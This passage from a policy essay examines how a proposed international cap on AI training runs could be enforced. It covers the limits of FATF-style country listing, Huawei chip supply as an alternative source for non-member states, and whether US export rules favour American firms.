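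The grey list of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has much less influence on rich or isolated states. The United Arab Emirates was on it from March 2022 to February 2024, yet foreign direct investment into the country rose to about $31 billion in 2023. North Korea has been on the stricter blacklist for more than a decade without changing its policies. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but never listed the country, although Ukraine asked it to. A computing list would probably have similar limits. It might influence Malaysia or Thailand, which need foreign investment, but not a state that built a data centre for its own military.

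Investors in computing already react to this kind of news. YTL Power, the parent of a Malaysian data-centre company that partners with Nvidia, lost an eighth of its market value within a week in November 2026, before the US rule appeared, as investors tried to judge its exposure to Megaspeed. Lenders had also put some Malaysian projects on hold because nobody could say when the chips would arrive, according to an adviser quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*.

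The larger problem is that listing countries works slowly. The United Arab Emirates took 23 months to get off the Financial Action Task Force's grey list. In that time, a site with 26,000 H100s could finish seven training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. A similar list could persuade governments to pass laws before havens develop, but members would need faster measures against a haven that already had its chips.

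### Chinese chips and the limits of supply pressure

Restricting chip supplies puts pressure on a haven only if it cannot buy chips elsewhere. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026. At about 0.8 of an H100 each, these would equal 480,000 H100s. A haven would need about 32,000 Ascend chips for the 10²⁶ FLOP run, or roughly 5% of the planned output. It would probably need more in practice because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, and the share would also rise if Huawei delivered fewer chips than planned.

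Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's production would equal about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power that year and fall to about 2% by 2027. He offered this as a reason to keep American export controls, and it suggests that Chinese chips won't replace Nvidia's in the world market soon. But a haven needs only a few tens of thousands of chips, which Huawei could supply even if its share of the market kept falling.

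For now, countries outside the agreement would have to compete with China's own developers for Chinese chips. Customers wait up to six months for large servers with these chips, according to Asianet Newsable, and Moonshot was still looking for Nvidia chips to train K3's successor. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, Beijing has blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 to protect its chipmakers, which adds to the shortage. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Ascend chips, but her office soon withdrew the statement. The project would have had about a tenth of the computing power in the example.

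This scarcity won't last if Chinese factories keep expanding. A Thai technology executive warned in 2025 that Thailand might turn to Chinese technology if it lost access to Western chips, according to Bangkok Post's *Jitters over ban on AI chip exports*. China's membership therefore matters more to the agreement than any possible haven's. Unless China joins and its chips come with the same conditions as American ones, a strict supply rule would mainly change which country a haven buys from.

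### Does the system serve American trade?

Governments asked to enforce such rules may suspect that the rules exist to help American companies, and the November rule gives them some grounds. A Malaysian cloud firm needs a licence to buy advanced chips, while an American competitor in the same city can buy them if its suppliers file reports. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser quoted by CNA, notes that the rule will affect companies renting from US cloud providers less than telecoms firms, research institutes and governments that want their own chips. The January 2026 rule on sales to China also protects American buyers. Its conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of those to customers in the United States, and bar sales that would take factory capacity away from American orders.

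Defenders of the rule can reply that American courts and regulators have direct power over a company with an American parent, so the exemption applies where the risk of diversion is lower. The rule also costs American firms business. Nvidia lobbied against it, and its customers in the region include some of the companies that will now need licences. These points are a good answer to the claim that the rule is only protectionism, but they don't justify treating two equally well-run data centres differently because of where their parent companies are based.

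The reply is weaker still for a cap on training runs, because the US rule sets no limit on runs by American companies or on American soil. A Malaysian official could fairly say that, by the standard of a 10²⁵ cap, the United States is outside the system. Before asking other countries to refuse business, the supplier states would have to accept the same cap and inspections at home, apply the licence conditions to every operator regardless of nationality, and let a body they don't solely control decide which countries qualify.
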